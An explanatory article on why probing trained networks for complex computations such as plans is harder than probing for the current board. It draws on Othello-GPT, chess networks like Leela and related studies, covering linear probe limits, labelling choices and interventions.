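# Why probing for complex computations is harder than probing for simple board features in trained networks

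## How probes read the current board

Probing is a way to find out what information a trained neural network holds as it processes an input. A researcher records the network's internal numbers on many inputs, then trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict a chosen quantity from them. If the probe does well on new inputs, the network contains that quantity in some form. Researchers have used probes to look for grammar, geography and the truth of statements in language models. Board games have become a popular test case because the rules determine the right answer at every point in a game.

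Probes can recover the current board almost perfectly from networks trained only on lists of moves. Using probes to show that a network plans, looks ahead or relates one move to another has been much harder, for several possible reasons. The researcher may not know how to label each example, or may choose the wrong form of probe. The probe may detect a simpler quantity correlated with the target, or may do the computation itself. The network may also not use the information that the probe reads. Researchers have come closest to dealing with all of these problems for the current board.

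### Networks, activations and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. An activation is the list at one layer and one position in the input. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs fit the training data.

Most of the networks in this field are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (pieces of text, or here, moves) and keeps an activation for every position. At each layer, attention heads first bring in information from earlier positions. Each head's learned weights determine which positions it draws on and what it copies from them. A multilayer perceptron, itself a small network, then processes each position separately. Both components add their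 output to the existing activation, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final activation into a probability for each possible next token.

To train a probe, a researcher freezes the network's weights, runs the network on many inputs, and stores the activation at a chosen layer with the correct label for each input. A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activation's values, and the answer with the highest score is its prediction. The probe outputs softmax(Wx), where x is the activation, W is a table of learned weights, and softmax is a function that turns scores into probabilities. For a square that can be empty, black or white, and an activation of 512 numbers, W has three rows of 512 weights. Each row is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the activation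 extends in that direction.

A nonlinear probe adds a layer between its input and output, commonly in the form softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The extra layer lets the probe combine several facts into a new one, which makes it more powerful but harder to interpret. Researchers train both linear and nonlinear probes by raising the probability of the correct labels, then score them on held-out examples because a probe can memorise its training data.

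A probe's score needs a baseline for comparison. A common one is the random-network baseline, which is the score of the same probe on a copy of the network with untrained weights. This baseline can be surprisingly high because an untrained network's activations still contain a scrambled version of its input, and a probe can often recover part of that input.

Even a good score shows only that activations correlate with labels. The usual next step is an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations during a run so that the probe would give a different answer, then checks whether the network's output changes as expected for that answer.

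### Othello and Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. It starts with two black and two white discs on the centre squares, and black moves first. A player moves by placing a disc of their own colour on an empty square so that an unbroken straight line of one or more opposing discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) lies between it and another disc of their colour. The discs in every such line then flip to the player's colour. A move that flips nothing is illegal. The game lasts at most 60 moves, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

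A list of moves shows directly which squares hold a disc, because a square fills when someone plays there and never empties again. The colours are harder to work out from the list, because a disc can flip many times in one game, and each flip depends on what stood on the rest of the line at that moment.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues used this property to test whether a network trained on sequences learns anything about the process that generates them. They trained a transformer, which they named Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. It had eight layers, eight attention heads per layer, activations of 512 numbers, and 25.3 million parameters according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026). Its vocabulary was 60 arbitrary tokens, one for each playable square. Nothing in the input indicated that B4 is next to C4, that a board exists,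 or that discs have colours.

Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games, in which a program chose each move at random from the legal ones. The synthetic version's top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of cases, against 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation cannot account for the low figure. The team also removed a quarter of the game tree from the training data by excluding every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and the error rate on test games was still 0.02%.

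They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Even at the best layer of the synthetic network, the linear probes misclassified 20.4% of squares, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network, so training the network seemed to have helped very little. The nonlinear probes' error fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer but stayed at about 25% on the untrained network. A powerful probe might in principle work out the board from a scrambled record of the moves, but then it should have done equally well on the untrained network.

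For the intervention, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activation by gradient descent, in small steps that each moved the probe's reading towards the desired answer, until the probe read a different disc there. They edited the latest position in the sequence and repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onward, because later layers otherwise use unedited information and partly restore the original disc. They then took the network's top predictions, as many as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 test cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, which used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more striking because the network cannot have met such boards in training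 and must have applied something like the general rule to them.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, uses that representation, and stores it in an essentially nonlinear form, but later work overturned the third conclusion.

### Mine and theirs

Many researchers expected networks to store features as directions in the space of activations, which a linear probe can read. Nanda held this view in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* and suspected that the nonlinear probe was doing part of the computation itself. The clue came from a single neuron, a unit inside a multilayer perceptron. It responded on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when those colours were reversed. Because the players alternate, in both cases D1 belongs to the opponent of the player to move, and E2 belongs to the player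 to move.

Nanda then trained one linear probe on positions with black to play and another on positions with white to play. Each was nearly perfect on its own half of the data, and their directions were nearly the negatives of each other. The direction's meaning therefore reverses at every move, which makes it hard for a single linear probe to fit all positions.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed this systematically on the same synthetic network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They kept the linear probe but used a relative encoding, with the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty" assigned from the standpoint of the player to move. Accuracy on held-out games rose to 99.6% at the best layer, compared with about 75% for the linear probe on absolute colours.

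A short derivation explains the gap. Take an occupied square. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and 0 if it belongs to the opponent, and let b be 1 if black is to move and 0 if white is. There are four cases:

| Player to move | Whose disc | m | b | Colour of disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Black | Theirs | 0 | 1 | White |
| White | Mine | 1 | 0 | White |
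| White | Theirs | 0 | 0 | Black |

The disc is white exactly when m and b differ. This relation is called exclusive-or, and it is the standard example of a function that a linear rule cannot compute. A linear rule on these two bits computes a score s = w₁m + w₂b + w₀ and classifies the disc as black when s is positive and white when s is negative. Classifying both black cases correctly requires w₁ + w₂ + w₀ > 0 and w₀ > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2w₀ > 0. Classifying both white cases correctly requires w₂ + w₀ < 0 and w₁ + w₀ < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2w₀ < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both. A linear rule can get three of the four cases right. For example, the score m + b − 1.5 fails only when white is to move and the disc is the opponent's. The actual probe has three scores instead of one, but its choice between black and white depends on the difference between two weighted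 sums, which is also a weighted sum, so the same argument applies.

In practice, a probe trained in the usual way tends to do worse than three out of four. If the four cases are equally common, neither bit alone makes black any more likely than white, so the weights that minimise the training loss are zero and the probe can only guess the colour. Averaged over a game, about 47% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc would score roughly 47% plus half of the remaining 53%, or about 74%. Nanda and colleagues measured 75%, and Li and colleagues just under 80%. The failed probe was reading little more than which squares had discs on them. Garg (2026) finds in *How High Is 0.6?* that a predictor that takes account of who placed each disc but ignores all flips reaches 80%, compared with 74% for the linear probe on absolute colours.

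This derivation assumes that the network does not also represent absolute colour directly. It could have used some of an activation's 512 numbers to do so, but then a linear probe would have found absolute colour, so the linear probe's failure is evidence that it did not. A nonlinear probe can compute the exclusive-or of the two simpler facts in its hidden layer, and Nanda thinks Li and colleagues' probe did this. If so, their probe recovered a real representation from the network but computed the final step itself.

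The relative encoding suits a network that has to predict moves for both players. If every disc on the board changes colour, black's legal moves become white's, so one set of weights can serve both players. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's, as one would expect if the network computes the board in relative terms.

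The new labels also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into the player's own by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activation at each layer. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as good as the gradient method's 0.12. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) have since repeated both results in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. Their linear probes were 99% accurate, and their edits left close to zero errors, even when they changed several squares at once.

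A further experiment, in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), tested whether the network keeps a second copy of the board somewhere else. It started with a probe that had 99.4% accuracy at the fifth layer. After that probe's directions were deleted from the activations, a new probe trained on what remained scored 33%, no better than chance among three answers. The linear code for a square therefore appears to be the only one at that layer.

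Probes can also read which discs the latest move flipped, and subtracting that direction from the network's activations changes its predictions too. However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. As the board fills up, most empty squares become legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough to predict them. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions as expected in those late positions, so the network seems to use more than one method in parallel.

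### Other networks and other games

The Othello result has held up fairly well in other settings, which matters because one network trained on one synthetic game would be weak evidence for general claims about probing. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learn the layout of the board, with similar features across models.

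Chess is a harder test because each side has six kinds of piece and the training games can come from people with a strategy. Li and colleagues had obtained weaker results from championship Othello, where their best nonlinear probe had an error of 9.4%, but they had few such games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the shortage of data was responsible and trained transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, more than 100 times as many. The networks received each game as plain text, one character at a time. A linear probe had to assign each square to one of 13 classes, one for empty and one for each of the six pieces in either colour. Its accuracy on held-out games was 99.6%, compared with about 75% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen trained separate probes for white's moves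 and black's moves, in line with the Othello finding, and so assumed the relative encoding without testing it against the absolute one.

Karvonen edited the network's activations to delete a piece it was about to move, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Without the edit, about 41% of the network's moves were legal on the altered board, and the illegal ones usually moved the missing piece. With the edit, 92% were legal. This is clear evidence that the network uses the board representation that the probe reads. The edit was less clean than in Othello, though, because deleting one pawn also made the probe's reading of the other pawns less distinct.

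Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about chess networks. They trained 24 networks and tested them against adversaries that played legal moves chosen to lure each network into an illegal reply. Every network made illegal moves, and the best adversary succeeded close to 100% of the time against most of them, although larger training sets helped. An adversary that tried to confuse the board probe was much less effective at provoking illegal moves. When it did provoke one, the probe had often read the board correctly. For the standard network trained on Lichess games, about 81% of the illegal moves were also illegal on the board that the probe reported. The changes to the activation that would most improve the board reading were nearly perpendicular to those that would most improve the next move.

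Part of the disagreement may come from which layers each team studied. Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, where the network must have its next move ready. In Karvonen's networks the board was most readable at the sixth layer of eight and the twelfth of sixteen, and Karvonen intervened on the activations directly. A network could use the board in its middle layers and carry a leftover copy to the end. If so, the weak link between board and output at the last layer is little evidence about the middle layers. The last-layer result does show that a probe can be almost perfect at a layer where the board it reads has little effect on the output.

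*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) covers the widest range of variations on Othello itself. In one variant, only the two outermost flanked discs flip. In another, a move removes flanked discs instead of flipping them, and a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own. A third keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the tokens that name the squares. The team trained some networks on a single game and others on a mixture of two. Linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" worked in every variant, though they scored somewhat lower at early layers and in the networks trained on two games.

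Chawla and colleagues also found that the mixed networks share one board code between games. They used the probe directions for ordinary Othello to edit the board in a game with different rules. These edits steered the predictions almost as well as edits with the matching probe. For the scrambled game, the two sets of directions at first looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.03 (1 would mean identical directions). After a rotation at each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, well above the 0.68 that the same procedure yields for random directions. The board code therefore does not depend on the particular names of the squares.

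### What makes the board an easy target

Several features of the board, independent of the network, help to explain these scores. The rules and the moves determine one correct label for every square at every moment. A short program can compute these labels, so a researcher can generate as many as the probe needs. Each position supplies 64 of them. Nanda and colleagues drew on 3.5 million games, though their probes stopped improving after about 100,000 training examples.

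The rules help the intervention just as much. If an experimenter changes one disc, the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves become legal or illegal, and the experimenter can compare the network's output with those moves. A researcher who wants to edit a network's plan has no such check, because the rules don't determine which future move the network has represented or what it should predict after the edit.

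Even a small loss of these advantages can lower a probe's accuracy. Chawla and colleagues studied move sequences that are legal both in ordinary Othello and in a variant that removes discs. Each sequence produces a different board under each set of rules, and both boards are correct. In a network trained on both games, the probe for the ordinary board was right on about 99% of squares at the fifth layer, while the probe for the variant's board was right on 67%. Such sequences are extremely rare in the variant's training data after a dozen moves, and the network had in effect defaulted to ordinary Othello. Anyone who had labelled the data with only the variant's board would have concluded that the network represents the position badly.

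The Othello-GPT work is a milder example of the same lesson. The first team knew what was on each square, but they missed the linear representation because labelling the pieces as black or white seemed the obvious choice.

### Identical boards, different predictions

A more serious objection is that even if the probes read the board, it is unclear what follows from that. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a network that tracks the state of a game should allow the same continuations after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. In their sequence compression test, they take two sequences with the same end state, have the network continue the first one 30 times, and check whether it also accepts each continuation after the second, meaning that it gives every token a probability above 1%. The pair fails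 if the network rejects even one continuation. A companion test, sequence distinction, uses two different states and measures whether the network separates out the continuations that are legal from only one of them.

The results of this test and a probe differed most clearly in networks trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The network trained on random walks through the street map almost always predicted a valid turn, and a linear probe located the current intersection with 99% accuracy. But the network's compression score was 0.50, meaning that for half of the states, it treated two routes to the same place as if different journeys could follow. In a network trained only on shortest paths, the probe scored 91% and compression was 0.10. The incoherence also affected navigation. When Vafa and colleagues forced random detours on 10% of the turns, the shortest-path network produced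 a valid route in only 8% of cases, down from 99% without detours.

Vafa and colleagues then tested the two Othello networks of Li and colleagues. The championship network scored 0.00 on compression, meaning that it treated identical boards differently in practically every pair. The synthetic network scored 0.98, and did equally well on distinction. When they replaced one move in ten with a random legal alternative, 97% of the synthetic network's games remained valid, compared with 5% of the championship network's.

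These figures partly support the probes, because the well-known probing result comes from the synthetic network, which passes the test. The two networks have the same architecture but different training data, so much of the championship network's failure must come from its data, which was far smaller and consisted of games by experts, who avoid most legal moves. A network trained to imitate experts also has a reason to treat two move sequences that lead to the same board differently, since the sequence gives information about who is playing. The probes also partly detected the difference between the networks. The championship network's error of 9.4% per square amounts to about six wrong squares per board, compared with about one for the synthetic network.

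The reply does not cover the taxi network trained on random walks. That network was trained on 91 million varied sequences and had a nearly perfect probe, but it still failed half of the compression tests. The test is strict, since one bad continuation in 30 is enough to fail. But a probe scores one position at a time and never compares two histories that should be equivalent, so it cannot detect this kind of fault.

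*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether networks trained to predict Othello moves organise their knowledge around the board. It trained them further on small sets of new tasks whose answers depend only on the board. A network that organised its knowledge this way should extend each new task in the same way to any two move sequences that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 on this measure, and an untrained transformer scored 0.71. When the networks were trained to output the board itself, the predicted board often had some squares wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The networks tended to group together boards with the same legal moves, which are interchangeable for predicting the next move. A linear probe does not reveal this grouping, because its labels already specify which differences between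 boards to look for.

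## What makes a target complex and how to label it

The rules of Othello determine the correct labels for the current board. Before training a probe for a plan, a researcher has to decide what counts as a correct label, because no rules define it. This decision becomes harder as the target becomes more complex. A target can be complex in at least four ways, which do not always occur together.

### Four lines of complexity

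One source of complexity is breadth, or how many parts of the input jointly determine the label. Whether a playable Othello square holds a disc depends only on whether someone has moved there. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a note by a team that reverse-engineered parts of Othello-GPT, found that the network mostly computes this in the first of its eight layers. For each playable square, one neuron fires when a player has just moved there, and attention heads bring in the same information from earlier moves. The owner of a disc depends on much more of the input, because later moves elsewhere on the board can flip the disc.

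The legality of a move is an even broader target. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that it depends on discs across the whole board and can't be determined from any simple local feature of the last move. For example, a move in a corner is legal if the corner is empty and its row, column or diagonal contains a run of one to six opposing discs that starts next to the corner and is followed by one of the player's own. Each of these three lines has six possible patterns, so legality depends on 18 patterns spread over 21 other squares.

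Apart from its breadth, a target can also be complex because it takes many steps that must happen one after another. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to track a row of objects through up to 100 reshufflings. Every reshuffling affects the final order, and combining 100 of them one at a time takes 99 successive steps. Combining neighbouring reshufflings in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until one remains, takes only seven rounds. Whether the total number of swaps is odd or even also depends on every reshuffling, yet a network can compute it in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. The number of steps therefore depends on the method as well as the target. Updating an Othello board move by move takes up to 60 successive steps, which an eight-layer network cannot complete in one pass, so Othello-GPT must do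 more of the work in parallel.

Some targets depend on what the network itself will do later. The third move in the line a chess network looks ahead along depends on the network, whereas the owner of an Othello disc is the same whichever network processes the game. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, faced this problem with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose network takes in a board and gives a probability for each legal move. They took their labels from the best line of play and left out positions where Leela chose the wrong move, because Leela might have been looking ahead along some other line there and they couldn't know which.

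Researchers can instead use the network's later moves as labels, as they have in Sokoban, a one-player puzzle about pushing boxes. However, the network chose those moves after reaching later positions, so they may differ from what it represented at the start.

Finally, a complex target may have no single correct label. If the opponent has two equally good replies that call for different answers, the position has no single correct third move. A whole plan is even harder to label, because it may include a different continuation for every reply.

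| Target | What fixes the label | Successive steps | Depends on future behaviour | Single correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a disc is present | One move | One | No | Yes |
| Who owns the disc | Many earlier moves | Up to 60 if done move by move, fewer in parallel | No | Yes |
| Whether a move is legal | About 20 squares, each with its own history | A few more than for ownership | No | Yes |
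| Third move of the best line in chess | The whole board | Two moves and a reply, considered in turn | Yes | Only if each choice is clear |
| A whole plan | The whole board | More for longer plans | Yes | Rarely |

The difficulty of probing a target linearly depends on how much computation remains between the activation and the label, so a complex target can be easy to probe if the network has already computed most of it. Legality is broader than ownership and takes more steps to compute, yet *From States to Dynamics* found that linear probes accurately separate legal moves from illegal ones. The probes can also distinguish between moves to an occupied square, moves that flank nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. This is probably because Othello-GPT was trained to predict legal moves, so it does most of the computation for legality itself.

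Clear labels helped too. The same team tried to detect illegal moves without labels, by measuring how far the activation shifts from one move to the next. This method ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one only about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Results, steps and procedures

Even with the right label, a researcher may want to learn different things from a probe. The target may be the result of a computation, such as the current board, or an intermediate step. The most ambitious target is the procedure, meaning which quantities the network computes, in what order, and from what. A probe reads the value of one variable at one place in the network, so it can find a result or a step. But a probe alone cannot identify a procedure, because a procedure consists of relations between many such variables.

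The reshuffling task shows why. Li, Guo and Andreas set out four procedures that a network might use:

- It could combine the reshufflings one at a time.
- It could combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs.
- It could compute the answer all at once in a fixed number of layers, which is possible when there are only three objects.
- It could first work out whether the number of swaps is odd or even, then find the rest of the answer by combining pairs.

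All four methods give the same final order, so a probe for that order at the last layer cannot distinguish them. The team therefore compared probe accuracy across layers. If the network works one step at a time, accuracy should rise steadily from layer to layer. If it works in pairs, accuracy should roughly double with each layer. The team also trained a probe for an intermediate step, whether the number of swaps is odd or even. If the network computes this first, a probe should be able to read it from the early layers.

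The models consistently matched one of the two procedures that use pairs. Which one they learned could depend only on the order of the training examples. Models that used pairs alone generally did better on longer sequences. Probe scores alone did not establish which procedure a model used, so Li, Guo and Andreas also used activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one from a run on a different input, to find which positions the output depended on at each layer. They describe the combined pattern of probing and patching results as necessary but not sufficient evidence for a procedure.

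In chess, decoding a future move from a network similarly doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. Jenner told Filan, in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that his team's results fit at least two algorithms. Leela might start from a desirable checkmate and work out how to prepare for it, or it might consider several first moves and judge each by what could follow. The third move is an intermediate step in both.

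A commenter on Jenner's 2024 post about the project, which has the same title as the paper, argued that a network could have learned to recognise a familiar combination of moves without working through it. The network would still need to represent whether the rook's later square will be available, so an experimenter would find important information on that square either way. Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between recognising patterns and looking ahead. Jenner thinks Leela is somewhere in between, partly because some attention heads seem to do the same job in many different positions.

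### A readable board from untidy rules

Othello-GPT is a good example of a messy procedure that produces a simple result. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, investigated how the network computes the board state that linear probes read so well. Their best guess was that it combines many independent rules instead of using a short general algorithm, and that each rule covers a small part of the board and is often but not always right.

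*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one of these rules. A neuron in the second layer fires when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 hold discs. It then shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning owned by the opponent of the player to move next. This is a sensible guess because the move must have flipped something, and any flipped discs now belong to the player who has just moved. But the move may have flipped discs in a different direction instead.

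In 13 of 50 test games, the opponent did not hold both B4 and C4 after the move to A4. In six of these, one of the squares was empty, and the neuron correctly did not fire. In the other seven, the player to move held at least one of the squares, and the neuron fired anyway. Later layers corrected the mistake, usually by the fourth or fifth. In the example where the team first noticed the rule, the rule explained only 20–25% of the change in the representation of C4 between the first two layers, so other components caused most of the change.

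A linear probe on a later layer recovers the board almost perfectly whether the network computed it with one simple algorithm or with hundreds of fallible rules that correct one another, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show which method the network used.

Lin and colleagues found similar rules for legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns like the 18 for each corner. For about three-quarters of them, they found a neuron in the fifth to seventh layers that detects the pattern almost perfectly. The neuron often also detects other patterns that make the same move legal.

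Later work supports part of this account. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* found that short decision trees describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer well. The researchers then switched off the neurons for a particular pattern and measured the probability of the move that the pattern made legal. On the 48 squares outside the centre, this probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with only 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules therefore affect the network's predictions, but the network must also have other ways to reach them.

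In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) tested whether single neurons follow rules for flipping discs. For each move, Maar kept the neurons that matched the relevant rules and replaced every other neuron's activity with its average. In the earlier layers, this reproduced the network's record of flipped discs no better than averaging every neuron. Maar considers this mild evidence against Lin and colleagues' account, but tested only one kind of rule and could not exclude a bug in the code.

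The contrast between a large set of rules and an algorithm is also debatable. A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post compared the network to a computer circuit for adding numbers, in which each part performs a simple logical check and none looks like addition. If a short description could generate all of Othello-GPT's rules, the whole set might count as an algorithm that runs in parallel.

Another commenter suggested that a transformer may have no tidier option. It would help to compute the board after move 20 from the finished board after move 19. But if the network finishes every board at the fifth layer, the board for move 19 is ready too late to be used for move 20. The network would therefore have to work from partly computed boards, which are only probably right.

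Language models may do arithmetic in a similar way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Meta's Llama3-8B answers problems such as 226 − 68. From layer 16 onwards, a linear probe could identify the correct answer among 1,000 candidates with high accuracy. But the team found no sign of a general method like the one children learn at school. About 200 neurons per layer did most of the computation. The team could match 91% of the most important neurons to simple patterns, such as a result between 150 and 180, and many of these neurons slightly raised the scores of answers that fitted their pattern.

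### Which future should the label describe?

In these examples, researchers at least knew the correct result, but Jenner's team did not when they began studying Leela. In a section of the post titled "Probing for complex things is difficult", Jenner writes that this was a bigger obstacle than expected. The team's first idea was to train a probe to predict future boards, but it was unclear which future boards Leela would represent, if any. Leela might represent only the most likely board, a probability for each plausible board, or separate boards for separate moves, such as one for the position after a knight move and another for the position after a rook move.

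These possibilities may sound like different descriptions of the same information, but they are not linear transforms of one another. A linear probe can therefore succeed with one label and fail with another. To see why, suppose that Leela is considering two moves, A and B, and that its activation linearly represents three facts about a square. Let p be 1 if A is the more likely move and 0 if B is. Let a be 1 if the square would be occupied after A, and let b be 1 if it would be occupied after B. A researcher who doesn't know this trains a linear probe to predict whether the square is occupied on the most likely future board. Four cases are enough to show the problem:

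| More likely move | p | Occupied after A (a) | Occupied after B (b) | Occupied on the most likely board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

A linear probe computes a score s = w₁p + w₂a + w₃b + w₀ and outputs "yes" when s is positive. When A is more likely, the score must be higher for a = 1, b = 0 than for a = 0, b = 1, which requires w₂ > w₃. When B is more likely, the order must be reversed, which requires w₃ > w₂. No weights can satisfy both conditions, just as none could satisfy the exclusive-or that made the linear probe fail for black and white discs. The activation contains everything needed to work out the most likely board, but the probe cannot use one fact to choose between two others.

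Linear probes also have difficulty with probabilities. If p can take any value between 0 and 1, the probability that the square will be occupied is pa + (1 − p)b. This formula multiplies quantities that vary between positions, but a linear probe can only multiply each quantity by a fixed weight.

### Two equally likely futures

Labelling each square separately can also produce an impossible board. Suppose White has one knight left, on b1, and is equally likely to move it to a3 or c3. Exactly one of those squares will hold a knight after the move. A label that averages the two futures square by square gives each square half a knight. Rounding up puts a knight on both squares, and rounding down leaves both empty.

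The averages don't show that the two squares are connected, because they would be the same if White were equally likely to end up with two knights or with none.

Labeling each square with its most likely content can still produce a board that matches no possible future. If the knight could also move to d2, and all three moves were equally likely, each of the three squares would have a two-thirds chance of being empty, so each would be labeled "empty". Together, these labels describe a board with no white knight, although every possible future has one.

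The standard board probe in Othello also treats each square separately. This is fine for the current board, because each square has one definite state. A researcher who uses the same design to probe for an uncertain future board assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the network stores its predictions square by square.

The researcher could instead use the move White actually played as the label. But if the two moves are equally likely, half of the labels will be a3 and half will be c3, so the probe would reach at most 50% accuracy even if the network represented both possible boards perfectly. The low score would reflect uncertainty about the future, but the researcher could easily mistake it for a sign of a weak representation.

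### What a failed probe leaves open

If a probe for future boards does no better than its baseline, the network may not represent future boards at all. It may also represent them in a way that does not match the label, for example as a separate board for each move when the label is the most likely board. Or the label may be right but the probe may have the wrong form, so that it cannot combine the pieces of information that give the answer. A larger training set would not show which explanation is correct.

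This ambiguity also arose in Othello, when the linear probe for black and white discs failed. Researchers had good reason to keep trying, because Othello-GPT almost always predicted legal moves, which would be very hard without some record of the board. Strong moves by a chess network are weaker evidence that it looks ahead, since it might have learned enough rules of thumb to find them from the current position. So when a probe for planning fails, it is much less clear whether the network plans at all.

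Trying more labels makes it more likely that a probe succeeds on one only because that label correlates with something simpler. A more powerful probe may also compute the future board itself, even if the network doesn't.

### Keeping only the clear positions

Jenner and colleagues avoided the labelling problem by using only chess puzzles in which the player has a single winning move at each turn and the opponent has a fairly obvious reply. They labelled each puzzle with the third move of the principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both players. They note that without restricting the puzzles this way, the third move would be impossible to predict well because it would depend on the opponent's reply.

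When one line of play has nearly all the probability, the most likely future board, the average of the future boards and the board after the best moves are almost identical. Restricting the probe to such positions therefore lets a researcher label them without knowing which of the three the network represents. But a successful probe on these positions cannot show which one the network represents when the future is less certain.

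The restriction also makes the results less general. The team kept only 2.5% of the original puzzles, mostly because they also wanted puzzles that a weaker network could not solve. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent replied by moving to the square the player had just moved to, often to capture a sacrificed piece. In the comments on the post, Jenner wrote that the mechanisms they found seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. Jenner also noted that chess engines much stronger than Leela's network can identify the correct reason for a move, but in more realistic settings there may be no examples where anyone knows for sure why an AI system acted as it did.

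The restriction also excludes the positions that would show whether Leela compares different lines of play, which search requires. The paper therefore claims only that Leela looks ahead, meaning that it uses a representation of future moves to choose its current one.

Jenner told Filan that the team tried a few positions with two winning first moves. When they interfered with one of the moves, Leela still evaluated the position as winning. When they interfered with both, its evaluation fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Leela seemed to be representing something like "at least one of these moves wins", which is not a future board. The team never turned this into a full experiment, partly because it was hard to find many suitable puzzles automatically.

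In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines of play, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Cruz used activation patching to disrupt the information stored on particular squares. Disrupting the destination square of one line's first move made Leela more likely to choose the other line, as expected. Disrupting the destination square of a line's third move often had the same effect, which suggests that Leela considers later moves in both lines when it chooses between them. If so, a probe scored against labels for only one line would be marked wrong whenever it detected the other, even though Leela was using both.

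## Probing for relations between squares

A probe trained on the right label can still fail if its form cannot express the target. The standard board probe reads one fact about one square, such as whether B4 holds an opposing disc. "Moving here makes it possible to move there" is a fact that depends on two squares together. In one puzzle in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, checkmate with a rook on h4 is the right third move only because White first sacrifices a knight on g6, which Black has to capture with a pawn.

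Leela suits probing for relations between squares because its network has a separate activation of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, whereas Othello-GPT has one for each move in the game. A probe can therefore compare the activation for the square where the first move lands with the activation for any square where the third move might land.

### Why a sum is not enough

The obvious approach is to give a linear probe both activations. Let h_y be the activation on a candidate square y, and let h_t1 be the activation on t1, the square where the first move lands. A linear probe gives the candidate the score a·h_y + b·h_t1, where a and b are lists of 768 learned weights and the dot stands for a weighted sum. The softmax then turns the 64 scores into probabilities:

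P(y) = exp(a·h_y + b·h_t1) / Σ_z exp(a·h_z + b·h_t1)

The sum in the denominator runs over all 64 candidates z. The factor exp(b·h_t1) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

P(y) = exp(a·h_y) / Σ_z exp(a·h_z)

The first move changes every candidate's score by the same amount, so it cannot affect their ranking. More training data or a more powerful function of the first move's activation, h_t1, would not help, because any term that depends only on h_t1 is the same for every candidate.

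A product avoids this problem. Suppose each activation contains a mark that is either +1 or −1, and the right candidate is the one whose mark matches the first move's. If there is one candidate with each mark, a sum gives the same candidate the higher score whatever the first move is. The product of the two marks is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, so the right candidate gets the higher score. This is the same exclusive-or that the linear probe for black and white discs could not compute, except that the two facts are now on different squares.

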